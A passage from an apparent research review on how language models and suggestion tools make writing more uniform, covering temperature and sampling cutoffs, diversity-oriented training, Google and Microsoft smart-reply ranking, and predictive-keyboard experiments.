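Five of the paper's own authors served as blind judges, reading summaries rather than full stories. They found the retrained model's sets of stories more diverse than GPT-4o's in every comparison, and said its set had the best story 68% of the time, against 24% for GPT-4o. Against a model with ordinary preference tuning on the same Reddit data, the retrained model won on diversity by 62% to 26%, with no significant difference in quality. The model with ordinary tuning also scored as more diverse than GPT-4o on the automatic measures, which suggests that some of the gain came from the varied human stories rather than the new formula.

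In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose training pairs in which the preferred answer was rare and good and the rejected one was common and poor. This raised story diversity by 74.6% with similar quality. *Diverse, not Short* reports gains from only 3,000 pairs, selected so that length didn't distort the comparison.

Springer and colleagues changed the first stage of training by putting a short description of the topic and contents before each document, so that the base model learned a wide range of descriptions. During fine-tuning, the model learned to write an answer from a description, but they kept this stage from directly training its choice of descriptions. When someone makes a request, the model generates a description and then writes an answer from it. This cut the loss of diversity to as little as a sixth of the usual amount. However, a developer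 would have to use this method from the start of training, whereas the pair-based methods work on existing models.

These gains may not extend to everything a reader would notice. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper, found that the emotional arcs and openings of AI stories still became more uniform under training meant to preserve diversity. The usual measures of wording and embeddings had not detected this.

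These studies also tested models writing alone. The essays in Padmakumar and He's study grew more alike mostly because of the text the model contributed, so a model that offers more varied suggestions should make people's essays more varied too, unless writers keep choosing the most familiar suggestion.

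## Temperature and other ways of drawing varied text from a model

Developers can change how a tool draws text from a model without retraining the model. The best-known setting is temperature, sometimes called the "creativity parameter". Raising it makes exact repeats rarer, but in most tests it changes wording more than ideas. Nobody knows yet whether a higher temperature makes different people's writing less alike, because the studies in which people wrote at different temperatures didn't compare their finished texts with each other.

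### How temperature changes the odds

A model first gives every possible next token a score. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the temperature, T, divides every score beforehand:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ [exp(z₁ ÷ T) + exp(z₂ ÷ T) + … + exp(zₙ ÷ T)]

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and higher ones spread it more evenly. In practice, a temperature of 0 means that the program always picks the most likely token. Raising each of the model's original probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the same result as the formula.

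Suppose two people each type "On Sunday we went to the", and the model gives "beach" a probability of 0.5, "park" 0.25, "market" 0.15 and "cemetery" 0.1. The chance that both people get the same word is the sum of the squared probabilities. At a temperature of 1, that is 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 + 0.01, or about 0.35.

| Temperature | beach | park | market | cemetery | Chance of the same word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
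| 0 (always the likeliest) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 lowers the chance of a match by about 0.22, but going from 1 to 1.5 lowers it by only 0.05. With four words to choose from, the chance can never fall below 0.25.

Small differences at each word add up over a phrase. If each of five words involved a choice like this one, two people would get the same phrase about 6% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 0.5% of the time at 1 and 0.2% of the time at 1.5. Long passages therefore almost never match word for word unless the temperature is very low, but they can still be alike in meaning. If the four words had been "beach", "shore", "seaside" and "coast", the draw would have changed the sentence's wording but barely its meaning.

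Temperature also has less effect once training has concentrated the probabilities. In the earlier example of a tuned model that favors one essay opening, two writers got the same opening 70% of the time. Raising the temperature to 1.5 would lower this to 49%, and raising it to 2 would lower it to 39%, still above the base model's 30% at a temperature of 1.

Temperature affects a tool's suggestions only if the tool draws words at random at some step. It divides every word's score by the same number, so it never changes how the words rank. A keyboard that always shows the three most likely words would show "beach", "park" and "market" at any temperature, and would never show a less likely word such as "cemetery".

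### Cutoffs, penalties and beam search

A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, and most of them make no sense in any given place. Each of these has a tiny probability, but their combined probability can be substantial, especially at high temperatures. A single absurd word can spoil the rest of the text, because the model bases later words on it. Most tools therefore remove unlikely tokens before drawing the next one.

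Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, such as 50. This is simple, but the number stays the same whether there is one sensible next word or several hundred. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, adds tokens in order of probability, starting with the most likely, until their total probability reaches at least p. With p at 0.85, it would keep "beach", "park" and "market", which total 0.9. When the model is nearly certain, it may keep just one token.

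Min-p sampling instead compares each token with the most likely one. If the minimum is a quarter of the top probability, the cutoff in the example is 0.125, so "cemetery" is excluded. If the most likely word had a probability of 0.2, the cutoff would fall to 0.05 and less likely words could stay.

All three methods make text more coherent by removing options, so on their own they make it more likely that two writers get the same word. Removing "cemetery" raises the chance of a match at a temperature of 1 from 0.35 to 0.41. If a developer adds this cutoff and also raises the temperature to 1.5, the chance is 0.37, which means slightly less variety than the original 0.35. In a real vocabulary, most of what a cutoff removes is nonsense, but it can also remove a rare word that someone would have liked.

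Min-p is meant to let developers use higher temperatures safely. In *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), Nguyen, Baker and colleagues reported that it improved both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures, and that people preferred the results. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalyzed the human ratings and found no advantage over older methods in quality, diversity or the balance between them. They said the original analysis left out data and used statistical tests incorrectly. On standard benchmarks, the advantage disappeared when they tuned every method equally. Nguyen and colleagues responded with a new human study, but Schaeffer and colleagues found no improvement there either. Min-p may still be a reasonable cutoff, but there is no good reason to expect it to make people's writing more varied than nucleus sampling would.

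Penalties address repetition within a text. A frequency penalty lowers a token's score a little more each time the token appears:

new score = old score − penalty × number of times the token has already appeared

A repetition penalty works similarly but doesn't grow with the number of times a token has appeared. The writing tool that Khan and Wester (2026) describe in *Seeing the Hivemind* divides an already used token's score by 1.06 if the score is positive and multiplies it by 1.06 if it is negative. Both kinds of penalty reduce repetition within a text, but two people with the same text so far get the same penalties, so the penalties don't necessarily make their essays less alike.

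Diverse beam search, which Vijayakumar and colleagues proposed in 2016, makes the options in a menu differ from each other. Ordinary beam search often ends with several candidates that are nearly the same sentence. The diverse version divides the candidates into groups and lowers the score of any word that an earlier group chose at the same position. Each writer gets a more useful list, but everyone with the same context still gets the same list.

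### What temperature does when models write alone

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) tested the popular claim in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* They prompted Llama 2-Chat, a feedback-tuned model, with "Write a story." and generated 100 stories at each of seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2. They kept only the 50 most likely tokens at each step because the text would otherwise deteriorate quickly at high temperatures. Then they compared each story with the one the model writes when it always picks the most likely token.

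The wording diverged from that baseline story even at temperatures below 1, and raising the temperature above 1 added little further difference. High-temperature stories were only slightly further from the baseline in meaning than low-temperature ones, and the two groups overlapped a great deal. The 100 stories covered a somewhat wider range at high temperatures. The researchers interpret these results to mean that a higher temperature makes an unusual story turn up sooner but doesn't let the model write stories it couldn't have written otherwise.

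In the same study, 36 people also rated stories from each temperature. Raising the temperature by 1 added about 0.3 points to a story's novelty on a five-point scale and made it about 0.24 points harder to follow. These are small effects from one prompt and one model that is now old, and the raters did not agree very closely about novelty. They also judged novelty only against the baseline story, so stories rated as novel could still be similar to each other.

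Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared whole plots in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* They took 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, along with human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that the writers had little time to borrow ideas. Ten models wrote stories for the same prompts. An automatic judge then compared one story with two others and chose which of the two had the more similar narrative.

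When one of the two candidates came from the same model as the first story, the judge chose it 80–90% of the time for most of the larger models. When the first story and one candidate both came from people, the judge chose the human candidate only 31% of the time, so it usually rated a person's story as closer to a model's than to another person's. The automatic judge agreed with human annotators 82% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 86% of the time.

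The temperature test used copies of Olmo 3 from three successive stages of training. For the copy with supervised fine-tuning but no preference tuning, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 lowered the rate at which the judge matched its stories to each other from 99% to 77%. The rate barely changed for the two copies that also had preference tuning. This fits the arithmetic above, since temperature has little effect once nearly all the probability is on one option. Changing the nucleus sampling settings had no consistent effect. However, the test stopped at a temperature of 1 and used a less accurate judge, which agreed with people 77% of the time.

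*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) tested higher temperatures with Llama 3.1. An ordinary instruction-tuned version at a temperature of 1.2 still produced less diverse stories than a diversity-trained version did at 0.8. Raising the temperature of the diversity-trained version slightly increased the variety of names, styles and tones in its stories, but hardly changed the mix of genres.

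Other tests found that a model's general style also persists as the temperature rises. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) reports no systematic effect of temperature on style. For *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), researchers had Llama 3.1 write documents for 1,000 prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1. A program that classifies texts by their style became only modestly less accurate at higher temperatures, and range of vocabulary was its most useful clue at every temperature. A reader who has learned to recognize AI prose would probably still recognize it at a temperature of 1.

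How much harm extra randomness does depends on the task. *Auxiliary-Hyperparameter-Free Sampling* (2025) tested several sampling methods on questions that require common sense. At a temperature of 0.5, all of them already produced text with very little repetition. Raising the temperature further made the answers much less accurate and hardly any more varied. For a factual email, a high temperature could add mistakes without adding any variety that people want.

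*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* compared stories by people with stories that AI had planned, written and revised. In the main experiment, the AI stories were far less diverse. But the researchers had set GPT-4 Turbo's temperature to 0.5 and used the same random seed every time. A fixed seed makes a program repeat the same random choices, so it could have caused much of the similarity. They therefore repeated the all-AI condition at a temperature of 1 with a new seed for each request. At every stage of drafting and revision, the new stories were more diverse than the earlier AI stories but still less diverse than the human ones.

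So cautious settings don't fully explain the difference between AI and human stories. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from temperature, because the seed also changed. The repeated condition also had no human participants, so it can't show how a temperature of 1 would affect stories that people write with a model.

### What temperature does when people write with a model

Writers may reject or rewrite strange suggestions, so more variety in the model's output won't necessarily make their texts more varied. In *Automated Assistance for Creative Writing with an RNN Language Model* (2018), Roemmele and Gordon studied how people respond to a model's suggestions. Their tool, Creative Help, suggested the next sentence of a story whenever the writer typed a help command. The sentences came from a small neural network, far less capable than current models, trained on about 8,000 books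 of fiction. The researchers randomly assigned 139 people to receive suggestions generated at a temperature of 0.6 or 1 and asked them to rate the suggestions from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatically correct | 3.42 | 2.35 |
| Coherent with the story | 2.46 | 1.97 |
| Original | 3.31 | 3.65 |
| Made the story easier to write | 3.14 | 2.29 |
| Influenced the writing | 3.59 | 2.60 |
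| Helpful | 3.20 | 2.43 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in originality. People also edited the suggestions less at the lower temperature. The average similarity between a suggestion and the author's version of it was 0.746 at temperature 0.6 and 0.635 at temperature 1, where a similarity of 1 means no changes.

A higher temperature could therefore make stories less alike, both by making the suggestions more varied and by leading people to rely on them less. The second effect is of little value if people rely on the suggestions less because they find them less useful. Roemmele and Gordon did not measure how similar the stories were to each other, so it is unclear whether either effect was large enough to matter.

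More coherent models may avoid this problem. Lee, Liang and Yang (2022) used GPT-3 to collect the *CoAuthor* dataset, in which 63 people wrote 1,445 stories and essays with lists of suggestions. Some sessions used a low temperature (0.2 for essays, 0.3 for stories) and others a high one (0.9 for essays, 0.75 for stories). For stories, the high setting also added a frequency penalty, so any differences could come from either change.

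One story prompt was about a little pig who builds a house out of depleted uranium and knows that living in it would poison him. In the researchers' example, all five low-randomness suggestions have him build a hut or a shed. The high-randomness suggestions also have him live in the basement, move next door or move a couple of miles away, so a writer can choose what happens rather than only how to word it.

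As a rough measure of new ideas, Lee and colleagues counted how often an accepted suggestion introduced a named person, place or other entity. In stories, 15% did so with high randomness and 10% with low. In essays, the figures were 9% and 6%. Writers later reused these names about as often at both levels of randomness, roughly a fifth of the time in stories and a seventh in essays. High randomness therefore made a small but real difference in stories. About 3 in 100 accepted suggestions supplied a name that the writer went on to use, compared with about 2 in 100 with low randomness.

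Essay writers shared the work with GPT-3 somewhat more evenly at a temperature of 0.9 than at 0.2. On a scale where 1 means that the person and the model took equal numbers of turns, the scores were 0.29 and 0.22. The difference was not significant for stories. With Creative Help, by contrast, a higher temperature made people rely on suggestions less. The results probably differ because GPT-3's suggestions still make sense at 0.9, while five similar suggestions at 0.2 give an essay writer little reason to ask for more.

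*Evidence-Centered Assessment for Writing with Generative AI* (Cheng, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed these sessions to see which actions people combined while working on a sentence, such as requesting a suggestion, accepting it and revising it. Temperature had no significant effect on these patterns, though they differed between stories and essays. The study tested two scores that captured only about a third of the variation in behavior, so temperature could have changed some habits that the scores missed.

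None of these studies measured diversity across human writers. Padmakumar and He did, but they kept the temperature at 0.9 throughout, so their experiment can't show its effect. The *CoAuthor* data are public and include many texts on the same 20 prompts at both settings, so researchers could compare diversity across writers at each setting without recruiting anyone. They would have to allow for people who wrote about the same prompt several times. The GPT-3 model in *CoAuthor* was a base model, and temperature seems to have more effect on models that have not been through preference tuning, so even a clear benefit in these data might not carry over to current assistants.

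### Asking for less typical text

If temperature mostly changes the wording, a tool may need to change its prompt instead. Zhang and colleagues, who traced part of the narrowing in tuned models to annotators' preference for familiar text, proposed such a method in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025). For example, the prompt asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, rather than for one joke. The program can then draw one of the five.

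The idea is that a tuned model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, but when it is asked for a range of jokes, its most typical answer is a range. In creative writing tests, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly, and more capable models tended to gain more. It needs no access to the model's scores, so it also works with commercial assistants. However, the model writes the probabilities as text, and they may not match the ones it computes.

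A writing tool could easily lose this benefit. If it generates five jokes and always shows the one with the highest stated probability, everyone will probably get the usual joke again. The tests measured the diversity of the models' outputs, not of texts people wrote with them.

Asking a model for something different seems less effective. Thennal D K and Hatzel had models write stories in turn, showed each model all the earlier AI stories for the prompt, and asked for one as different as possible. The stories became somewhat less alike but were still much closer to each other than to human stories. In a writing tool, this would also require showing the model what other users had written, which many of them would not want.

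Khan and Wester's Semantic Repulsion Technique needs no text from other users. It first asks the model for 12 responses to the writer's prompt and averages their embeddings to estimate what the model usually writes. It also collects phrases that the model overuses, such as "AI uprising" in science fiction. Then it generates new text with adjusted scores:

new score = score from a larger model − λ × score from a smaller model − phrase penalty

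The writer sets λ with a slider. The subtraction lowers the score of words to which both models give a high probability. The phrase penalty is 4 for tokens in the overused phrases and 0 for all others. A penalty of 4 by itself divides a token's odds by about 55. Subtracting the smaller model's scores can also promote nonsense, so the program limits repetition and excludes tokens to which the larger model gives a very low probability. These controls are necessary because, with the subtraction alone, perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text, rose from 4.5 to about 54,000.

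On creative prompts with λ at 1.2, the average distance from the usual response was 0.50, compared with 0.27 for ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 1.5 gave erratic results that were not consistently further from the usual response. The distance between the technique's outputs rose by much less, from 0.40 to 0.49. Homogenization depends on this second distance, because writers who all move away from the usual story in the same direction can still end up with similar stories. Relevance also fell, from 0.56 to 0.48 across all tasks, as λ rose from 0 to 1.2.

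Sixteen people who regularly use AI for creative tasks rated the outputs without knowing which system produced them. On a five-point scale, they gave the technique's outputs higher average scores than ordinary ones for usefulness (3.60 against 3.10) and coherence (3.92 against 3.48). The difference in originality (3.40 against 2.85) was not statistically significant. The participants did not write with the tool, so the study did not measure diversity across human writers either.

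The tool also draws a map of the model's responses and marks the most common ones with a yellow zone. Before hearing an explanation, only four of the sixteen understood what the zone meant, and six thought it marked the best responses. A writer who made that mistake would steer toward the text that everyone else was getting.

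## How smart replies are ranked and filtered

Smart replies show the effect of ranking most clearly, because users usually see only three. Google and Microsoft have both described how they picked the three and how changing the method affected clicks.

### Google's 2016 system

*Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that Google built for its email app Inbox. The program first estimated whether the recipient was likely to answer an email from their phone, and it offered suggestions for only about 11% of emails.

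The engineers had prepared the possible replies in advance. They started with a few million of the most common sentences people sent and sorted them by intent, such as thanking someone or declining. They defined about 100 intents by hand, with a few examples of each. An algorithm then applied these labels to similar sentences and found more intents, and human raters checked the results.

This preparation already removed some variety. The engineers wanted replies that nobody would find jarring, so they tried to keep out misspellings ("your the best!"), endearments ("thanks hon!") and slang ("yup, got it thx"). Someone who writes "yup, got it thx" could pick only a tidier version.

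For the email "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", the program then worked like this:

1. A language model scored the prepared replies by how probable each was as an answer. The top three were "Yes, I'll be there.", "Yes, I will be there." and "I'll be there."
2. The program lowered the scores of replies that would suit almost any email. "Yes!" dropped out of the top ten, and "Sure, I'll be there." moved to the top.
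3. It went down the list and skipped any reply with the same intent as one it had already kept.
4. It checked whether the list let the person say no. If at least one of the top two replies was positive and none of the top three was negative, it searched the negative replies separately and put the best one in third place.

The person saw the suggested replies "Sure, I'll be there," "Yes, I can," and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow." The first two count as different intents, although most people would read them as the same answer.

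The fourth step was necessary because the model gave refusals low scores. Kannan and colleagues suspect that people say yes more often than no in email, or that they refuse less directly. Without this step, users could usually have agreed with one tap but would have had to type a refusal.

When Google turned off the diversity steps and showed the three top-scoring replies, the click-through rate fell by about 7.5%. With the steps on, 45% of the suggestions people used were in the first position, 35% in the second and 20% in the third, which usually held the reply added for variety.

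### Maximal marginal relevance

Google's rule treats any two replies as having either the same intent or different ones. Maximal marginal relevance, which Carbonell and Goldstein proposed in 1998, uses degrees of similarity instead. It builds a list one item at a time. At each step, it scores every remaining candidate and adds the one with the highest score. In words, the formula in *Max-Sum Diversification, Monotone Submodular Functions and Dynamic Updates* (2012) is:

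score = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the most similar item already chosen

The developer sets λ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 ranks items by relevance alone, and a value of 0 ranks them only by how much they differ from the items earlier in the list.

Suppose a friend writes "Can you help me move on Saturday?" and a program has four candidate replies, two of them nearly identical. The numbers are invented, and λ is 0.5. "Sure!" is the most relevant, so the program picks it first.

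| Reply | Relevance | Similarity to "Sure!" | Score for second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure! | 0.90 | – | already chosen |
| Sure thing! | 0.88 | 0.95 | −0.035 |
| Sorry, I can't. | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| What time? | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

"What time?" takes second place, although it is the least relevant of the four. To fill third place, the program also compares the remaining replies, "Sure thing!" and "Sorry, I can't.", with "What time?". If each is more similar to "Sure!" than to "What time?", their scores don't change and "Sorry, I can't." takes third place. Ranking by relevance alone would have selected "Sure!", "Sure thing!" and "Sorry, I can't."

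The result depends heavily on λ. At λ = 0.9, "Sure thing!" scores about 0.70 and "Sorry, I can't." scores 0.59, so the near-duplicate returns in second place. *Vector Retrieval with Similarity and Diversity* (2024) points out that the effect of changing λ is hard to predict when similarity comes from embeddings with many dimensions, so developers have to find a good value by testing.

The formula can only select from the candidates it is given. *End-to-End Autoregressive Retrieval via Bootstrapping for Smart Reply Systems* (Towle and Zhou, 2023) argues that this is the main weakness of diversifying a list afterwards, because the first search often returns candidates that are too similar. If all the candidates mean yes, changing λ cannot add one that means no. Google's separate search for negative replies avoids this problem, but only for yes and no.

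### Microsoft's test on Skype

*Diversifying Reply Suggestions using a Matching-Conditional Variational Autoencoder* (Deb, Bailey and Shokouhi, 2019) describes a way to make Skype's smart replies more varied. The replies came from a fixed set of about 30,000. The existing model might answer "Want to meet up for lunch?" with "Sure", "No problem!" and "Ok". The goal was a set more like "Sure", "Sorry I can't" and "What time?"

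The researchers tried three ways to make the suggested replies more varied. The first merged replies that differed only in small ways, such as punctuation or a synonym. The second was a faster approximation of maximal marginal relevance that compares each candidate with all the others at once. The third was a new model that represents the unknown intent of a reply with random numbers. For each message, the program draws 300 sets of these numbers. Each set produces a slightly different ideal reply, and the closest of 15 leading candidates gets a vote. The three candidates with the most votes appear on the screen.

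At least five people judged the suggestions for each of 2,000 test messages:

| Method | Lists with near-duplicates | Wrong replies |
|---|---|---|
| Existing model alone | 48.6% | 7.2% |
| With merging | 31.7% | 7.8% |
| With merging and the strongest use of maximal marginal relevance | 13.3% | 13.6% |
| New model with merging | 19.9% | 8.0% |

Maximal marginal relevance removed the most duplicates but nearly doubled the rate of wrong replies, because it chose lower-ranked replies to add variety. The new model removed fewer duplicates but barely raised the rate of wrong replies.

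Microsoft gave the new model to 10% of Skype users for two weeks and compared them with users of the existing system, which already merged near-identical replies. The new model raised the click rate by 4.71%. It raised clicks on the second suggestion by 10.3% and on the third by 6.7%, but the change for the first was too small to distinguish from chance. Microsoft then switched all Skype users to the new model. The live test did not include maximal marginal relevance, so it doesn't show how that method would affect clicks.

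### Different options, but the same ones for everyone

These tests show that a varied list is more useful to the person reading it, but everyone may get the same list, as with diverse beam search. Google's method involves no random draws. Microsoft's does, but adding up 300 votes removes most of the randomness, so two people who receive the same message would probably get nearly the same list.

Suppose a thousand people get the same request, see the same three replies and each tap one. If their choices split 45%, 35% and 20%, like the clicks in Google's data, two people picked at random will send identical text about 37% of the time. An even split would lower this to 33%, which is the minimum for three replies, however different they are.

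Replies that people type themselves seem to vary far more than suggested ones. In a sample of 10 million replies of up to ten words or punctuation marks, Kannan and colleagues found that more than 40% occurred only once. Their system produced about 12,900 different suggestions a day, belonging to 376 intents, and people used 4,115 of them. It screened hundreds of millions of emails daily. If it screened 200 million, each suggestion was offered for about 5,000 emails a day on average.

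Better suggestion lists could increase homogenization because people use them more. If 10% of replies came from suggestions, a 4.71% rise in clicks would bring the share to about 10.5%. But a list that includes a refusal helps people express disagreement, which preserves variety in their positions even as their wording converges. Neither company reported how similar the sent messages were, so we don't know which effect is larger.

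### Smart replies in conversation

In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues studied how smart replies change live text chats. In their first experiment, 219 pairs of workers from the online job site Mechanical Turk discussed how the site should handle unfairly rejected work and had to agree on three changes. The researchers chose at random, separately for each person, whether that person could use Google's smart replies. Nobody knew whether their partner had them or which of their partner's messages were suggestions.

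Smart replies made up 14.3% of messages on average, and people who had them sent 10.2% more messages per minute. Their messages were also slightly more positive in tone, but this difference was no longer significant when the researchers left out the smart replies themselves. Receiving more smart replies from a partner seemed to make people's own messages more positive, including the ones they typed.

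After the chat, people who suspected their partner of using smart replies a lot rated them as less cooperative and more dominant, and felt less close to them. But suspicion was only weakly related to actual use (a correlation of 0.22), and actual use made people rate their partners as more cooperative and feel closer to them. The finding about actual use is stronger evidence of cause and effect because it relies on the random assignment, while the finding about suspicion is only a correlation and may arise because people suspect partners they already dislike.

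In the second experiment, each of 291 pairs chatted with Google's smart replies, only positive replies, only negative replies, or none. Chats with negative replies were about a third of a standard deviation more negative than chats with Google's. Google's replies didn't make chats significantly more positive than having no replies, so the evidence that ordinary smart replies make people sound more cheerful is mixed. The differences between the groups almost disappeared when the researchers removed the smart replies from the text. Padmakumar and He found something similar with essays, where the loss of variety came mainly from text the model contributed.

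A change in average tone is different from homogenization, because everyone could become a little more cheerful and still write very different messages. Hohenstein and colleagues suggest that people's language may become more alike over time, but they did not test this. In their first experiment, they also excluded six pairs who had mostly just tapped smart replies and so probably wrote the least themselves.

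### Learning from what people accept

Google has measured what happens when it adjusts ranking to get more clicks. Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*, described a faster successor to the 2016 system. They trained it to tell the real reply to an email from other people's replies, picked at random. Common phrases often turned up among these wrong answers, so the model learned to avoid them and suggested long, specific replies. To correct this, the engineers changed the score:

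final score = model's score + α × log(probability of the reply in general)

The added term depends only on the reply, so a common phrase gets the same advantage whatever the email is about. Google chose α through experiments with live users. The click rate on suggestions was 67% of the 2016 system's before the change and 88% after it. The suggestions also became shorter and more generic.

Without the added term, the suggested replies to "Did you manage to print the document?" were "It's printed.", "I have printed it." and "Yes, all done." With it, they were "Yes, I did.", "Yes, it's done." and "No, I didn't." The second list is blander, but only it includes a negative reply. The 2016 system had needed the opposite correction, a penalty for generic replies. In both cases, the engineers wanted the replies that people would find most useful, which Google judged largely by clicks.

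A program can also learn from clicks automatically. The customer support bot in *Contextual Bandit Applications in Customer Support Bot* (2021) records the clicks on each option in each situation. To rank the options, it randomly draws a click rate for each one from a plausible range based on that record, then combines it with a similar number based on survey answers.

This could reinforce common phrases. People may tap a reply partly because it comes first, and a program that treats every tap as a sign of quality will then keep it first. Google's figures of 45%, 35% and 20% fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the model had also scored the first reply highest. The feedback loop through training data could add to this, since by 2016 Smart Reply was helping with 10% of the replies people sent from Inbox on their phones.

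The support bot's random draws partly protect against this. If one option was clicked 45 of the 100 times it was shown and another is new, the new one would get the higher click score about 55% of the time, because the plausible range for its click rate is so wide. A program that always ranked by the number of past clicks would never show it. But random draws only give new phrases a chance, and a common phrase will still win if people prefer it.

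Google found that favoring common replies raised clicks and made suggestions more generic. Each round of clicks may then narrow the next round of suggestions, creating a loop, but this is an inference. Liapis and Panagopoulos note that most studies of AI-assisted communication cover single sessions or limited samples and don't explain how such effects might add up to change a whole community's language.

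### Email products in 2026

According to Google, Gmail's Suggested Replies match the user's tone and can now include details from their past emails, such as flight times or a child's soccer schedule. Blake Barnes, who leads Gmail's product team, told Fortune (2026) that the AI also learns the greetings and sign-offs a person typically uses. Personalization works only in English and requires a paid AI plan or an eligible work account.

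In February, *More personalized and proactive assistance in Gmail coming to business customers* (Barnes, 2026) announced a personalized version of Help Me Write that draws on a user's past emails, chats and files. It would go first to business customers in a testing program.

Microsoft still offers three short replies in Outlook, in more than 20 languages. Its Copilot assistant can write longer ones. The user picks a reply option or writes their own, chooses a tone and length, and gets a draft, according to Microsoft's *Create quicker responses using Reply with Copilot in Outlook for Mac*. These settings let people vary the style, but everyone chooses from the same tones.

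Personalized replies may come to text messages next. Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Google Messages is working on personalized Smart Replies*, found unreleased code that would let people choose between basic replies and ones that match the tone of the conversation. So far, Google Messages has suggested much the same replies whether someone is texting a boss or a friend.

Personalization should make wording more varied, and details from a person's own inbox are unlikely to appear in everyone's replies. It may do less to vary what people decide to say. In Google's example, an aunt asks whether she should bring cake instead of pie to a family gathering. If the model tends to agree to such offers, many people could accept the cake, even if each reply is written in a different style.

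## The length and timing of predictions shown while typing

Smart replies appear before a person has written anything, whereas predictive keyboards and inline completions appear in the middle of a sentence. Research on writing suggests that people choose many of their words as they write rather than in advance, so a mid-sentence prediction can appear in time to change which words they choose.

*Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020) tested whether small losses of detail from accepting suggested words accumulate. In its example, a writer has typed "a tennis player is swinging his racket on a" and means to continue with "green tennis court". The keyboard shows the three most probable next words, which include "tennis" but not "green". Typing "green" and a space takes six taps, while accepting "tennis" takes one. If the writer accepts "tennis", the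 sentence is still true and makes sense, but it no longer mentions the color.

### Photo captions with and without predictions

The researchers had 109 people caption 12 photos each on their own touchscreen devices, which produced 1,308 captions. They asked for specific and accurate captions and paid a bonus for the best ones. Each person wrote four captions with each of three keyboards. One keyboard always showed three predicted words, another never showed any, and the third showed three only when the most likely word passed a probability cutoff. The researchers set the cutoff so that predictions would appear at the start of about half the words.

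The predictions came from a small neural network that had learned from captions of similar photos. It had no access to the photo itself.

The researchers counted a word as predictable if it was one of the model's three predictions before the writer had typed its first letter. They applied this test to every finished caption, including those written without predictions, so the count depends on what people wrote, not how they entered it.

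| Average per caption | Always visible | Only when confident | Never visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 13.86 | 13.36 | 14.62 |
| Predictable words | 8.31 | 7.53 | 7.93 |
| Unpredictable words | 5.55 | 5.83 | 6.69 |
| Share of words that were predictable | 61% | 57% | 55% |

Showing predictions all the time mainly led people to use fewer unpredictable words. They used 1.14 fewer per caption than with no predictions (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.60), a drop of about a sixth. They also used slightly more predictable words, but this difference could be due to chance.

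A later look at the data suggested that many of the missing words were adjectives, especially colors. For example, one caption with many unpredictable words describes "an old brown train pulling away from a small train station" next to a baby blue building. A more predictable caption of the same photo reads "a train pulling into a quaint train station".

Arnold and colleagues think people sometimes skipped a word, like "green" in the tennis example, and sometimes replaced a specific word with a predicted one, such as "hitter" with "man". To see how often skipping could occur, the researchers searched the 436 captions written without predictions for places where the keyboard would have offered the word after the next one. They found 488 such places, and 69% of the captions had at least one. The words that could have been skipped included "red", "white" and "small". Both explanations are tentative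 because the researchers thought of them after seeing the results.

People wrote their longest captions on the keyboard where they had to type every letter. If they had only wanted to tap less, they would have written their shortest captions on it, so saving effort can't be the whole explanation.

Predictions did help people type faster on average, although the benefit shrank for faster typists, and some of the fastest slowed down. The keyboard without predictions produced 73 of the 124 captions with typos, and people found it more tiring. When the researchers asked which keyboard had been most helpful for accuracy, specificity and speed, people chose the one with always-visible predictions 206 times, the one with high-confidence predictions 101 times, and the one without predictions, which preserved the most unexpected words, 20 times.

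The experiment measured how predictable the captions were, but not how similar they were to each other. More predictable captions are probably also more similar, since everyone had the same model, but they don't have to be. For example, if nearly everyone would have mentioned a red shirt, and predictions lead them all to drop "red", the captions lose detail without becoming more alike. The data are public and include about 36 captions of each photo from each keyboard, so researchers could measure how similar the captions are.

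The experiment may also overstate the effect of an ordinary phone keyboard. The model was trained on captions much like the ones people were writing, and when 48 people ignored the predictions in a practice round, the software encouraged them to repeat the round and use the predictions.

### Single words and whole phrases

Longer predictions seem to have a stronger effect. *On Suggesting Phrases vs. Predicting Words for Mobile Text Composition* (Arnold, Gajos and Kalai, 2016) compared two keyboards that differed only in how much of a prediction people could see. Twenty students committed to which restaurants they would review, then each wrote four reviews of at least 70 words. Both keyboards had three buttons with one predicted word on each, and tapping the same button repeatedly inserted the same phrase on either keyboard. One keyboard also previewed the phrase by showing the five words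 most likely to follow in small blue text under each predicted word.

| | Single words | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Words that people inserted by tapping a prediction | 28% | 45% |
| Words that were on offer when people entered them | 51% | 63% |
| Words on offer that people typed out anyway | 44% | 28% |

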